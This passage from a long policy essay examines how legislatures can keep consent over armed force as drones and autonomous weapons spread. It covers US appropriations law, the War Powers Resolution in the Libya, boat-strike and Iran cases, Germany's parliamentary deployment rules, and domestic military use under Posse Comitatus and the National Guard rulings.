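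Cheap drones might restore some of the balance, since citizens can buy them too. Ukraine has held off a larger army partly with such drones, but it also had a government, an army, factories and foreign aid. Madison expected state governments to lead the resistance. They might buy drones today, but they would mostly depend on the federally funded National Guard for trained people. A legislature that refuses consent can't rely on armed citizens to enforce its decision, so it has to use money and law.

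### The 1904 and 1948 opinions

Government lawyers have held since 1904 that the American two-year rule on army money does not cover weapons. That year, Solicitor General Henry Hoyt approved a contract for the army to pay patent royalties on guns, even though the payments might continue for more than two years. He read the rule as covering only money to raise and support an army "in the strict sense of the word 'support'", not the means an army uses in its operations.

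Hoyt gave several reasons, which Congress's audit office reproduced at length in a letter to a congressman (GAO 1973). He thought that raising an army was different from equipping it, and that the framers would have written a limit on equipment plainly if they had wanted one. He argued that the power to declare war must include the power to prepare for it, which often takes longer than two years. He also pointed out that the government may not promise money that Congress has not appropriated, so if the limit covered weapons, Congress could never contract for a fort or a cannon that took more than two years to finish.

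In 1948, Attorney General Tom Clark applied Hoyt's view to the new Air Force's aircraft and found "no legal objection", according to WikiLawSchool's *Constitution of the United States/Art. I/Sec. 8/Clause 12 Army*, whose passage matches the government's own commentary, the *Constitution Annotated*. GAO concluded in 1973 that, on this view, the two-year rule covered only money for personnel and for operation and maintenance, but added that judging the constitutionality of acts of Congress was not its job. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

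The law professors Matthew Lawrence and Mark Nevitt think Hoyt was wrong. In Just Security's *The Constitution's Forgotten Term Limit on Military Power*, they point out that he cited no dictionaries or statutes from the founding period. Dictionaries of the time defined "support" broadly enough to include supplying what someone needs, and early Congresses funded cannons and horses in the same annual acts as soldiers' pay. They also dispute GAO's reading of the 1941 debate on lending arms to the Allies. GAO had noted that committee reports endorsed Hoyt's view. But a minority of members called it unconstitutional, and they won an amendment that ended the relevant powers after two years.

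Hoyt's point about long contracts is more practical, but Lawrence and Nevitt answer it too. The government can sign a contract for several years and vote the money every two years, as it often does with grants. Suppliers would charge more to cover the risk that Congress stops paying. Lawrence and Nevitt estimate the extra cost at up to $20.3 billion a year, or about 2.4 percent of defence spending. Their historical argument seems stronger, but more than a century of practice favours Hoyt, and courts are usually reluctant to upset military budgets.

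The difference between paying soldiers and buying weapons mattered less while weapons were useless without soldiers. Congress could let the money for guns last indefinitely and still control the army through the pay of the people who fired them. In the illustrative example, the two-year rule covers the entire cost of the soldiers. For the machines, it covers only the $1 billion a year for upkeep, if Congress votes that money as operation and maintenance, and not the $10 billion purchase. On Hoyt's view, one Congress could lawfully buy the whole force, leaving later Congresses to vote only on its upkeep.

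A court might still decide that Hoyt's exception does not reach this far. He exempted spending to "arm, equip, and render effective" armies that Congress had already raised. If autonomous machines replace soldiers, there may be no army of people to equip, and buying the machines could itself count as raising an army. Levy and McNellis support this kind of reading by arguing that "armies" should mean any permanent, centrally commanded force that can coerce people continuously, whatever the government calls it. They are writing about the federal immigration agencies, which received four years of funding in 2025, but their definition does not mention soldiers and would fit a fleet of armed drones. The government's obvious reply is that a drone is still a weapon, and the word "weapon" has covered steadily more capable machines since 1904.

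Levy and McNellis also propose a rule for Congress itself. Any member could object to funding for such forces that lasts longer than two years, and the funding would drop out of the bill unless two-thirds of the chamber voted to keep it. In the House, a simple majority could still waive the rule. The proposal has the advantage of not depending on the courts. But Levy and McNellis accept GAO's narrow reading and apply the rule only to personnel, operations and maintenance. Unless Congress added the purchase of autonomous weapons, the rule would not cover most of the cost of creating a machine force.

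### Money for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Trump administration's budget for fiscal 2027 was an early test of whether Congress would agree to buy such a force. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems. At a hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said that its budget would go from $225 million to $55 billion, more than 240 times as much, as The Cipher Brief reports. She asked whether the department's rules on autonomous weapons were keeping up. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said they needed updating.

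The administration sought most of the money through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The $350 billion request included $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The Pentagon argued that this route gave it more flexibility for large, one-time investments. The reconciliation law of 2025 had made its defence money available for four years. If Congress had passed the new request on similar terms, a simple majority could have funded a very large drone force all at once. At the 10 percent upkeep rate in the earlier example, later Congresses would have voted on about $5.5 billion a year.

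Congress has not agreed to the request. In July 2026 the Republican-controlled House adopted a budget plan that allowed its armed services committee only $60 billion of the $350 billion requested through reconciliation. The Senate has not adopted a plan, and both houses must adopt the same one before they can pass a reconciliation bill. Democrats won both houses in the 3 November elections, so Republicans have until 3 January 2027 to pass a bill without them. By early December reconciliation appeared to have reached a dead end, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, although Trump still insisted that nobody could cut his request.

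The annual bills would give the group far less than the request. House appropriators approved $1 billion for it in June, as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports, and a bill that Senate appropriators released in November would provide $3 billion. The Senate figure is about a twentieth of the request, but about 13 times what the group had in 2026. Neither bill is law, and as of early December the Defense Department is running on a stopgap that expires on 11 December, keeps spending at 2026 levels and forbids most new programmes.

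So the legislature's power over money has worked here, at least for now, against a president whose own party controlled both houses. The recorded objections were mostly about budgeting and hardly at all about liberty. The House committee called the split between annual money and reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". Senate appropriators complained that one-time money gives manufacturers no reason to invest in factories, and they moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the annual bill to make the funding steadier. They want to buy more drones on a regular schedule, which would still suit a consent rule because Congress would have to vote each year before the force could grow. But annual votes would not let Congress shrink a force it had already bought. The Senate committee also warned that multiyear contracts lock up growing shares of the budget and leave less room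 to change course.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Plans for a headquarters have grown quickly. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reported that in April 2026 Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee to expect a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would have been part of an existing command. On 30 September he announced a full Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027. It would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers over equipment and money that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Hegseth wanted to "fuse procurement with operations". He also set up Project Agincourt, a team to prepare the command, under Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

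Vincent reports that a new unified command requires a statute, but the National Law Review says existing law already lets the president create one if he notifies Congress within 60 days, and cites Space Command in 2019 as an example. The National Law Review's account is more specific and probably right. It adds that the command's special powers over budgets and purchasing may need legislation, and that the Senate would have to confirm the commander. The president could therefore set up a headquarters by himself, but perhaps not the command that Hegseth described.

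The Senate Armed Services Committee had already drafted something similar in Section 917 of its defence authorisation bill for 2027, which would permit a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to test equipment. Its purchasing powers would be narrower than those the Pentagon wants. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said the command would standardise how all the services use unmanned systems. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* expect it to duplicate existing work and lobby for its own growth. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute predicted it would act as "a sales team for robotics and autonomous systems".

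A separate budget line would help a legislature that wanted to control the force, even if the critics are right about the lobbying. Members could see one figure for the command and cut it, which is harder when the money is spread across several services. A statute could also attach conditions from the start. But Section 917 is only in the Senate committee's bill, and in July the full Senate failed, by 50 votes to 46, to begin debate on it. The House passed its own version without the section, 216 to 212. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, but the chairman of the House committee has cast doubt on the command. If Congress enacts no final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire.

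The Pentagon is preparing for that outcome. In a memo of 30 November, West and Strasiser set 31 December as the deadline for discussing the new powers with Congress and kept delegation by the secretary as the fallback. Such delegation may be lawful. Congress gives the secretary broad powers over his department, and he can let subordinates use many of them. He can't delegate a power that Congress never gave him, or spend money for a purpose it hasn't funded. But he can put one office in charge of drone programmes that Congress approved separately, without asking Congress whether to combine them.

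Much of the reorganisation is already under way on that basis. Under Hegseth's 30 September memo, a small Pentagon office coordinates spending on unmanned systems and recommends how to shift money between programmes, although the services keep most of the funds. The next day, the Army's acting secretary ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and told the Army to speed up work on autonomous combat vehicles and weapons so that units would have them by fiscal 2028.

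West and Strasiser want the president to receive a nominee for the new four-star post by 7 January, four days after the new Congress meets. Senators would then have to decide whether to confirm a commander, perhaps before either full chamber had voted on whether the command should exist.

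## Consent to war when no soldiers are at risk

In the United States, Germany and some other countries, the government is supposed to get the legislature's approval before it fights a war abroad, even though the legislature has already agreed to keep an armed force. This requirement rests on the idea that people who bear the burdens of a war will be slow to approve one. Unmanned weapons reduce one of the main burdens, the risk to a country's own soldiers, and they have given American presidents a legal argument for continuing some attacks without asking Congress.

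### Kant on the costs of war

Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of this idea in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). He wanted every state to have a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government with separate legislative and executive powers. Such a government needs its citizens' consent to go to war. Kant expected them to hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own property, repair the damage and live with the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property risks none of this and keeps his banquets and hunts, so he can start a war for trivial reasons.

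The argument works only if the people who consent are also the people who suffer. That link was already weak before armed drones existed. The United States stopped conscripting soldiers in 1973, and most American voters can now support a war without expecting to fight in it. Machines could remove much of what remains of the first burden on Kant's list, having to fight. They do not remove the other burdens, and an enemy can still retaliate.

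### The War Powers Resolution

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war but does not define war. In *Libya and War Powers*, his testimony as the State Department's legal adviser, Koh (2011) explained that the executive considers the "nature, scope, and duration" of an operation when deciding whether it is a war. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on what it may lawfully do, had written in an April 2011 opinion that a war in this sense typically exposes American personnel to significant risk for a substantial period. On that reading, the constitutional test depends partly on danger to soldiers.

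Congress tried to set a firmer limit in the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. A president who sends forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where they are imminent, must report to Congress within 48 hours. He then has 60 days to obtain authorisation or withdraw, plus up to 30 more if the troops need that time to leave safely. Congress also ruled out treaties and funding votes as substitutes for authorisation, according to NDTV's *Why 60-day War Powers Resolution Deadline Doesn't Constrain Presidents* (2026). As with the English Mutiny Acts, the executive is supposed to lose its authority if the legislature does nothing.

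The resolution also let Congress end an operation at any time by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president cannot veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of this kind, and most lawyers now think the provision is unconstitutional. Congress can still pass a joint resolution, but the president can veto it. A president therefore needs majorities in both houses to continue an operation if the 60-day limit applies, while his opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto and stop it if the limit does not apply.

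Much therefore depends on the meaning of "hostilities", which Congress did not define. A separate duty to report applies when "combat-equipped" forces enter a country, even if they do not fight. But Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution* explains that the executive takes "combat-equipped" to mean forces with weapons such as mortars, or machine guns that need more than one person to operate. A fleet of armed drones that arrived with a few technicians might not trigger this duty.

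### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began air strikes in Libya to protect civilians from Muammar Gaddafi's forces. On 4 April the United States handed command to NATO and moved to a supporting role, which still included strikes on air defences and attacks by Predator drones. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out on 20 May. Congress had not authorised the operation, but President Obama continued it.

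Koh defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June. He started from a 1975 letter in which government lawyers had defined hostilities as a situation where American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. He gave four reasons why Libya did not qualify. American forces had a limited mission in support of NATO. They faced little danger, with no casualties and no troops on the ground. Without ground troops, the conflict was unlikely to escalate. Finally, American forces were using little force, having dropped a tiny fraction of the munitions used in Kosovo in 1999.

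This argument depends on Koh's view of the law's purpose. He maintained that Congress in 1973, with Vietnam in mind, was mainly worried about the safety of American forces and about a war it could not get them out of. He found support in the wording, since the clock starts when the president introduces forces "into hostilities", which suggests danger to those forces. He also denied that his theory was indifferent to the deaths of foreigners.

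Critics had a good answer in the 1973 House committee report, which said the committee chose "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict" and included confrontations "in which no shots have been fired" but armed conflict was a clear and present danger. Koh replied that the report did not make clear what either term meant, and that Senator Jacob Javits, a principal sponsor, had deliberately avoided a definition. That is a fair point about the outer limits of the word, but much weaker evidence that a missile strike falls outside it. Congress passed the resolution soon after a fight with Nixon over the bombing of Cambodia, so it almost certainly had air attacks in mind.

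Past practice does not settle the matter. Koh cited Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, where earlier presidents did not apply the 60-day rule even though American troops died in the fighting. These examples mostly show presidents taking a narrow view of a limit on their own power. But presidents of both parties, before and after Libya, have reported missile and air strikes as hostilities even when the danger to American forces was minimal. President Clinton did so for his 1998 strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan, and President Trump did so for his 2017 and 2018 strikes on Syria.

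Obama's lawyers disagreed about Libya, and the Office of Legal Counsel opposed the position he adopted. Koh could cite congressional leaders who agreed with him, including John Kerry, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. But the committee approved a text stating that the operations, including "precision strikes by unmanned aerial vehicles", were hostilities.

Koh accepted that he might have reached a different conclusion if any of the four factors had been absent or present to a different degree. Many unmanned campaigns would pose little danger to American personnel and a low risk of ground war. But a large drone campaign not led by allies would fail his tests of limited mission and limited force.

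### The boat strikes of 2025

On 2 September 2025 the Trump administration began killing people it accused of smuggling drugs by boat in the Caribbean, and later in the Pacific. By 2 November it had announced 15 strikes and 65 deaths. It had reported the first strike to Congress on 4 September, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired on 3 November. Shortly before the deadline, T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities and that the administration would seek neither an extension nor approval, according to the Daily Herald.

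An unnamed senior official argued in the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements* that the law covers only operations that endanger American service members. Unmanned aircraft carried out most of the strikes, flying from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger anyone aboard the ships. By this reasoning, the 60-day limit never applied and would not apply however many boats the drones destroyed.

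Only one of Koh's four factors, the limited risk to American forces, clearly remains in this argument. The United States was leading the campaign, and the official did not claim that it was using little force. Under this argument, the number of people killed and the length of the campaign no longer matter. The argument also does not depend on the weapons being autonomous, since people were still operating the drones.

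Just Security's main objection is that the administration also claimed to be in an "armed conflict" with the smugglers. If "hostilities" is the broader term, an armed conflict without hostilities makes no sense. The objection is strong, but it also applies to the Obama administration, which took a similar position on Libya. Koh confirmed in *Questions for the Record* (2011) that American forces were in an armed conflict there for purposes of international law.

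The argument could also weaken the special procedures that force a vote in Congress on ending an operation. These procedures also refer to hostilities, so a president could claim that a resolution passed under them does not cover attacks from a safe distance. Before the deadline passed, the Senate had rejected one attempt to block the boat strikes.

### Iran in 2026

The war with Iran put many Americans at risk, so the administration could not use the same argument. The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on 28 February 2026. Trump notified Congress on 2 March, and a ceasefire followed in early April. On 1 May, when the 60 days expired, he wrote to congressional leaders that there had been "no exchange of fire" since 7 April and that the hostilities had "terminated". Yet CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* (2026) reports that more than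 50,000 American service members were still in the Middle East, that the navy was blockading Iranian ports, and that he wrote in the same letter that American forces remained at risk.

The 1975 definition of hostilities connects this case with Libya. If hostilities require an exchange of fire, they can end as soon as the shooting pauses, even though the forces stay in place. Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy* rejects the legal claim and calls the statement about no exchange of fire "highly misleading". The *Letter to OLC* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kelly, argues that the blockade was itself a form of hostilities, because American courts and government lawyers have long treated a blockade as an act of war. Unmanned ships and aircraft could make such a blockade easier to maintain, and if the other side chose not to shoot,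 requiring an exchange of fire would keep the War Powers clock from ever starting.

The ceasefire collapsed in July, and the administration began a new 60-day count. Senators of both parties asked whether the administration was evading the law, according to IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026). Even with the extra 30 days for withdrawal, that count would have run out by late October. In November American forces struck Iran's Qeshm Island, and the administration described the strikes as defensive.

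In June 2026 both houses of Congress passed a concurrent resolution directing the president to withdraw from the Iran war, the first time they had done so under the 1973 War Powers Resolution (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). Trump ignored it. The Senate narrowly defeated another resolution in September, and a third vote failed by 48 to 51 on 19 November.

### Whether voters still respond

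Some defenders of unmanned weapons would say it is no loss if citizens no longer have to fight, which was the first burden of war Kant listed. A government should not expose soldiers to avoidable danger, and it would be perverse to keep them in danger so that voters pay attention. Lower risk can also make a good intervention possible. Koh credited the Libyan operation with helping to prevent a massacre in Benghazi, and a president who expected heavy American losses might not have ordered it. But the same weapons also make bad interventions easier, and the duty to protect soldiers is not a reason to skip the vote on whether to go to war.

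A survey experiment is the most direct way to find out whether weapons that keep their users out of danger make people more willing to use force. Researchers could describe the same attack to randomly chosen groups, change only whether a pilot is in danger, and compare how many people approve. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two similar experiments in the United States for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American forces. That fits Kant's argument, but agreeing to use a weapon in a given situation is different from agreeing to start a war, and survey respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers.

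The war with Iran affected American voters in 2026 through higher fuel prices, with diesel passing $6 a gallon. In a CNN poll that summer, 67 percent of respondents thought Trump's decisions on military action in Iran had harmed American interests, according to Știrile ProTV's *Camera Reprezentanților îi cere lui Trump să pună capăt conflictului cu Iranul* (2026). Voters in the November elections named the war and its effect on the economy among their top concerns, as CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports. Vice President JD Vance wrote afterwards, "The reason we lost is the war."

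This supports the view that the public still reacts to cost and failure. The war had directly cost the government about $38 billion by 1 August, according to a Congressional Budget Office estimate in Mediafax's *Deputații americani votează pentru retragerea trupelor SUA din confruntările cu Iranul*. That is roughly $110 per American. The government can borrow that money, but drivers had to pay for fuel right away, and fuel prices probably did more to turn them against the war.

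The boat strikes had no comparable effect on household budgets. They differ from the Iran war in scale and in many other ways, so the comparison proves little by itself. Still, it suggests that Kant's restraint is most likely to fail in small, cheap campaigns against people who can neither shoot back nor disrupt trade. Voters also had to wait eight months for an election in which they could punish the decision to attack Iran, whereas Congress had meant the 60-day clock to force a decision much sooner.

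### Germany's definition of a deployment

In Germany, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to deploy armed forces, normally in advance. *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes*, a paper by a commission at the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, notes that in 2009 the court placed this rule in the untouchable core of the constitution.

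The act that sets out the procedure (Bundestag, 2005) defines a deployment as any case in which "Soldatinnen oder Soldaten der Bundeswehr" (soldiers of the German armed forces) are involved in armed operations abroad, or can be expected to become involved. The government's request must include the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, and the expected length and cost of the mission. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but not amend it, and it can later withdraw its consent.

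This wording works better for remotely piloted drones than the American argument does, because the test is whether soldiers are involved, not whether they are in danger. A soldier at a base in Germany who fires a missile from a drone over another country is surely involved in an armed operation.

It is harder to tell whether the act covers autonomous weapons. A soldier who activates one is probably involved as well, but the act exempts preparation and planning. The explanatory memorandum, reproduced in IALANA's *Begründung Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz* (2012), confirms that only the actual military deployment needs consent. If soldiers load the target criteria weeks earlier and a contractor launches the weapon, the government could call all of the soldiers' work preparation. A court might reject that, since the 1994 ruling concerns the deployment of armed forces and does not depend on the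 act's definition.

The headcount is a more immediate weakness, because a request for 50 soldiers could cover five drones or 5,000. For minor missions, the government can also use a simplified procedure, in which consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or five percent of members ask for a debate within seven days. The mission must involve only a small number of soldiers, as almost any unmanned mission would. It must also be of clearly minor importance and must not amount to taking part in a war, so a large drone campaign should still require a full vote.

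### A rule based on force used

A legislature could require its consent based on what its forces do to other people, whether or not those people can strike back. Congress has already moved towards this. FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, points out that in 2019 Congress treated refuelling other countries' aircraft for the war in Yemen as hostilities, and in 2020 it treated the drone killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani the same way. These resolutions show how Congress understands "hostilities", but Trump vetoed both, so they did not change the law.

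A new definition could cover any lethal force abroad by the armed forces, or by a weapon they have activated, wherever the operator is. For an autonomous weapon, the time limit should run from activation, since it may be impossible to know in advance when the weapon will attack. A blockade should count even if nobody resists it. All attacks on the same opponent within a set period, such as a year, should count as one operation, so that a president can't restart the time limit after every pause. The definition would need a narrow exception for self-defence, covering the shooting down of an incoming missile but not a later strike on the base that launched it. In Germany, the Bundestag could extend its definition to the armed forces' weapons as well as their soldiers, and require the government to state how many uncrewed weapons it plans to send.

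The main objection to such a rule is in Koh's testimony. He warned that reading the law too mechanically could cut off an operation that deserves to continue, such as one to protect civilians. The risk is real, but 60 days gives a president time to make his case to Congress. Eleven senators had already introduced a resolution to authorise the Libyan operation, and Koh urged Congress to pass it. A stricter definition would have made the operation depend on that vote.

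Better wording would not have stopped the Iran war, because American forces were plainly fighting and the president disregarded a direct instruction from both houses. Congress could add a ban on spending for any operation that passes its deadline without approval. A spending ban ended the bombing of Cambodia in 1973, but one would have less effect on machines and munitions that the military already owns. Senator Tim Kaine, who has led the Democrats' efforts to end the war, told Murray (*Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*) that "we can't make a president follow the law" and that his party was considering using upcoming government funding negotiations instead. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Democrats may demand an end to all money for the war before they agree to another stopgap spending bill.

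## Martial law and armed force used at home

A government that uses its armed forces against its own population faces different legal limits from one that attacks another country. Many of these limits come from disputes over martial law, in which military rule over civilians replaces ordinary law and courts. Under full martial law, civilians must obey a commander's orders, and military officers try those who disobey.

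People often use the term "martial law" for milder arrangements. In a state of emergency, a constitution or statute gives the government extra powers, such as the power to impose a curfew, but civilian officials exercise them and the courts stay open. When troops aid the police, they may guard a building or block a road, and anyone the police arrest still goes before an ordinary judge. The English also once used "martial law" to mean military justice, the law that governs soldiers themselves, as in the Mutiny Act of 1689.

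### The open-courts test

In the 1620s Charles I was at war with Spain and then France, and the soldiers he had lodged in English homes were causing trouble. He gave commissioners the power to use martial law to try soldiers, sailors and any "dissolute persons" who joined them. In the Petition of Right (1628), Parliament complained that the commissioners had executed people whom only the ordinary courts could lawfully condemn, and that other offenders had escaped punishment by claiming that only martial law applied to them. Charles needed money from Parliament, so he accepted its demand to revoke the commissions and issue no more.

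The petition did not explain when martial law might be lawful. Sir Edward Coke, one of its main drafters, offered a test in a legal treatise published the same year. He wrote that a country was at peace when its courts were open and could protect people from violence.

The US Supreme Court adopted a similar test after the Civil War. In October 1864 soldiers arrested Lambdin Milligan, a lawyer who opposed the war, at his home in Indiana. A military commission convicted him of conspiring against the government and sentenced him to hang, although the federal court in Indianapolis was sitting as usual. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), all nine justices held that the commission had no power to try him. Justice David Davis wrote for five of them that martial rule "can never exist where the courts are open" and working without obstruction. The danger had to be real and present and to have closed the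 courts, so a threatened invasion was not enough. The other four justices thought Congress could have authorised such trials but had not.

Hawaii's governor declared martial law in December 1941, on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and the army closed the courts and began trying civilians for ordinary crimes. In 1944 a military judge sentenced Lloyd Duncan, a shipyard worker, to six months in prison for fighting with two Marine guards. The Supreme Court ruled in *Duncan v. Kahanamoku* (1946) that such trials were unlawful. It relied on the statute that governed Hawaii, which allowed martial law but, in the Court's view, did not allow the army to replace the courts with its own tribunals. The Court therefore did not decide whether Congress could have authorized such trials in clearer words.

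Both rulings came after the danger had passed. Milligan had spent about 18 months in custody, and martial law in Hawaii had been over for 16 months.

### Soldiers as police

*Milligan* bars military officers from taking the place of judges, but it does not settle whether soldiers may patrol a street and hand suspects over to the ordinary courts. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the US Constitution does not fully prohibit this and that the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 partially prohibits it.

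The Posse Comitatus Act is named after the group of people whom a sheriff could summon to help him keep order. After the Civil War, federal marshals used soldiers in this way in the South, partly to protect Black voters, and southern Democrats in Congress wanted to stop them. The act makes it a crime to use any part of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force "to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. It does not cover the Coast Guard, or the National Guard while a governor commands it. The maximum prison sentence is two years, but prosecutors have hardly ever charged anyone, so the act works mainly through the advice of military lawyers and through lawsuits.

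The most important exception is the Insurrection Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* connects to Congress's constitutional power to call out the militia. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* quotes its main provisions. The president may send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or when obstruction or rebellion makes it "impracticable" to enforce federal law through the courts. He may also use them against domestic violence or a conspiracy that deprives people of their civil rights, or that "opposes or obstructs" the execution of federal law. Read literally, those last words could cover a few protesters blocking a government van. The president must first order the people involved to disperse, but he does not need a vote in Congress, and the act sets no time limit. The act does not authorise martial law, since the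 troops enforce existing law and the courts stay open.

Presidents have rarely invoked the Insurrection Act in recent decades. The Federation of American Scientists mentions two cases, in the US Virgin Islands after a hurricane in 1989 and in Los Angeles during the 1992 riots. In 1827 the Supreme Court held that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia, and the Trump administration argues that courts cannot review a decision to invoke the act at all. Braver (2026), in *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History*, responds that courts should examine the statute's history before deciding how far to defer. Braver and Desai (2026), in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly*, argue that this history also substantially limits the act's broadest trigger.

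In early 2026 Vice President Vance wanted to invoke the Insurrection Act against protests over immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Alaska Native News' *‘Alarm’ at White House After Vance and Miller Pushed Insurrection Act*, which relays *The New York Times*, reports that the lawyer Will Scharf objected that the act was meant for armed rebellions, and that James Blair, then a deputy chief of staff, asked what it would give the administration that it lacked and nobody had a good answer. Federal immigration agents were already on the streets and had killed two people. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to these agents because they are civilians.

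### The National Guard cases

In June 2025, President Trump took control of 4,000 members of the California National Guard under Section 12406, a more obscure statute, instead of the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 lets the president call the Guard into federal service in case of invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The lawsuits that followed were about whether he could take over the Guard at all and what the troops could lawfully do once deployed.

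Commanders in Los Angeles received an oral instruction that some law-enforcement tasks, including crowd control, fell under a "constitutional exception" to the Posse Comitatus Act. Defense Secretary Hegseth then put the exception in a memo that allowed crowd control, temporary detention and quick searches to protect federal property, The Cipher Brief reports. After a three-day trial, Judge Charles Breyer rejected the exception in September 2025 and found that the troops had systematically enforced civilian law (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). In one operation, they arrived with Humvees although the government's own documents showed no threat to federal functions there, according to the Long Beach Post.

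Under Breyer's order, which the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) published, executing the laws includes arrests, searches, security patrols, traffic control, crowd control, evidence collection and interrogation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge rules Trump deployment of National Guard to Los Angeles*, the remaining troops could still guard federal buildings. The government appealed the order.

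The dispute over the takeover itself lasted longer. Breyer blocked it within days, but on 19 June 2025 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). The panel thought courts owed the president a great deal of deference, and another panel followed its reasoning after he sent troops to Portland, Oregon.

The Supreme Court took a different approach in *Trump v. Illinois* in December 2025, when Trump wanted to use the Guard in Chicago. Six justices decided that "regular forces" meant the professional military, though both sides had assumed it meant civilian police. The president could therefore call up the Guard only if the military could not do the job. Five of the six added that this test probably applies only where the military could legally do the job, which the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids. The government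 had claimed an inherent power to use troops to protect federal property, and said that doing so was not "executing the laws". The five replied that a statute about executing the laws could not then authorise the Guard to protect federal property. Justice Kavanaugh, the sixth, relied on the narrower ground that the president had not yet determined that the military was unable to act.

The preliminary ruling did not decide whether the claimed protective power exists, but Trump withdrew the troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. Even Justice Alito, who dissented, acknowledged that the country had traditionally been wary of using soldiers as police, as Law Dork reports.

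On 23 October 2026, more than 16 months after the Los Angeles deployment began, the panel that had let it continue ruled two to one against it. The majority defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole, and held that Trump had shown nothing close to one. The dissenting judge thought the panel should not have ruled because the government had tried to drop its appeal, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules*. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, sees little immediate effect, since the troops had long gone home, but considers the ruling important because it confirms that courts can review such decisions with only limited deference.

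National Guard troops are still deployed in Washington, D.C. The capital has no governor, and the president commands its Guard directly. In November 2025 a judge ruled the deployment unlawful, but an appeals court let it continue while considering the case. The court heard arguments in October 2026 and had not ruled when *Pete Hegseth Expands National Guard's D.C. Deployment* (Glenn) reported in November that about 2,950 troops remained. The Pentagon has extended the mission to January 2029. *Hegseth Authorizes National Guard To Use Military Vehicles, Boats, Patrol Cars* (Frudd, 2026) describes new guidance that lets the Guard use up to 60 marked patrol cars, as well as tactical vehicles and boats. Guard members may not pursue suspects or make arrests, so federal officers must travel on the boats to do that.

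The administration has also turned strips of land along the Mexican border into six "national defense areas", where soldiers may detain trespassers because the land legally belongs to a military base. On 14 August 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel decided that soldiers may also arrest trespassers who have just left such an area, as CBS News' *Justice Department expands military's power to detain migrants accused of trespassing* reports. *OLC's Dangerous, and Wrong, Opinion About the Posse Comitatus Act* (Mirasola, 2026) argues that neither the statute nor the case law supports this, and that the same reasoning could be applied well beyond the border.

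The law professors William Banks and Stephen Dycus concluded in their 2016 book *Soldiers on the Home Front* that the rules for using the military at home "are a mess" (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists). In *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, McCord (2026) proposes replacing them with a single statute that has enforceable limits and judicial review.

### Germany's closed list

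Article 87a of the German constitution allows the armed forces to act for purposes other than defence only where the constitution expressly permits it. Parliament therefore can't create an exception by ordinary statute, as the US Congress can. The main exceptions are natural disasters, very serious accidents, and an organised armed uprising that threatens the state or its democratic order. The government may use troops against an uprising only if the police are not enough, and it must withdraw them if either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat, which represents the states, demands it. In the United States, the president could veto an attempt by Congress to end a deployment.

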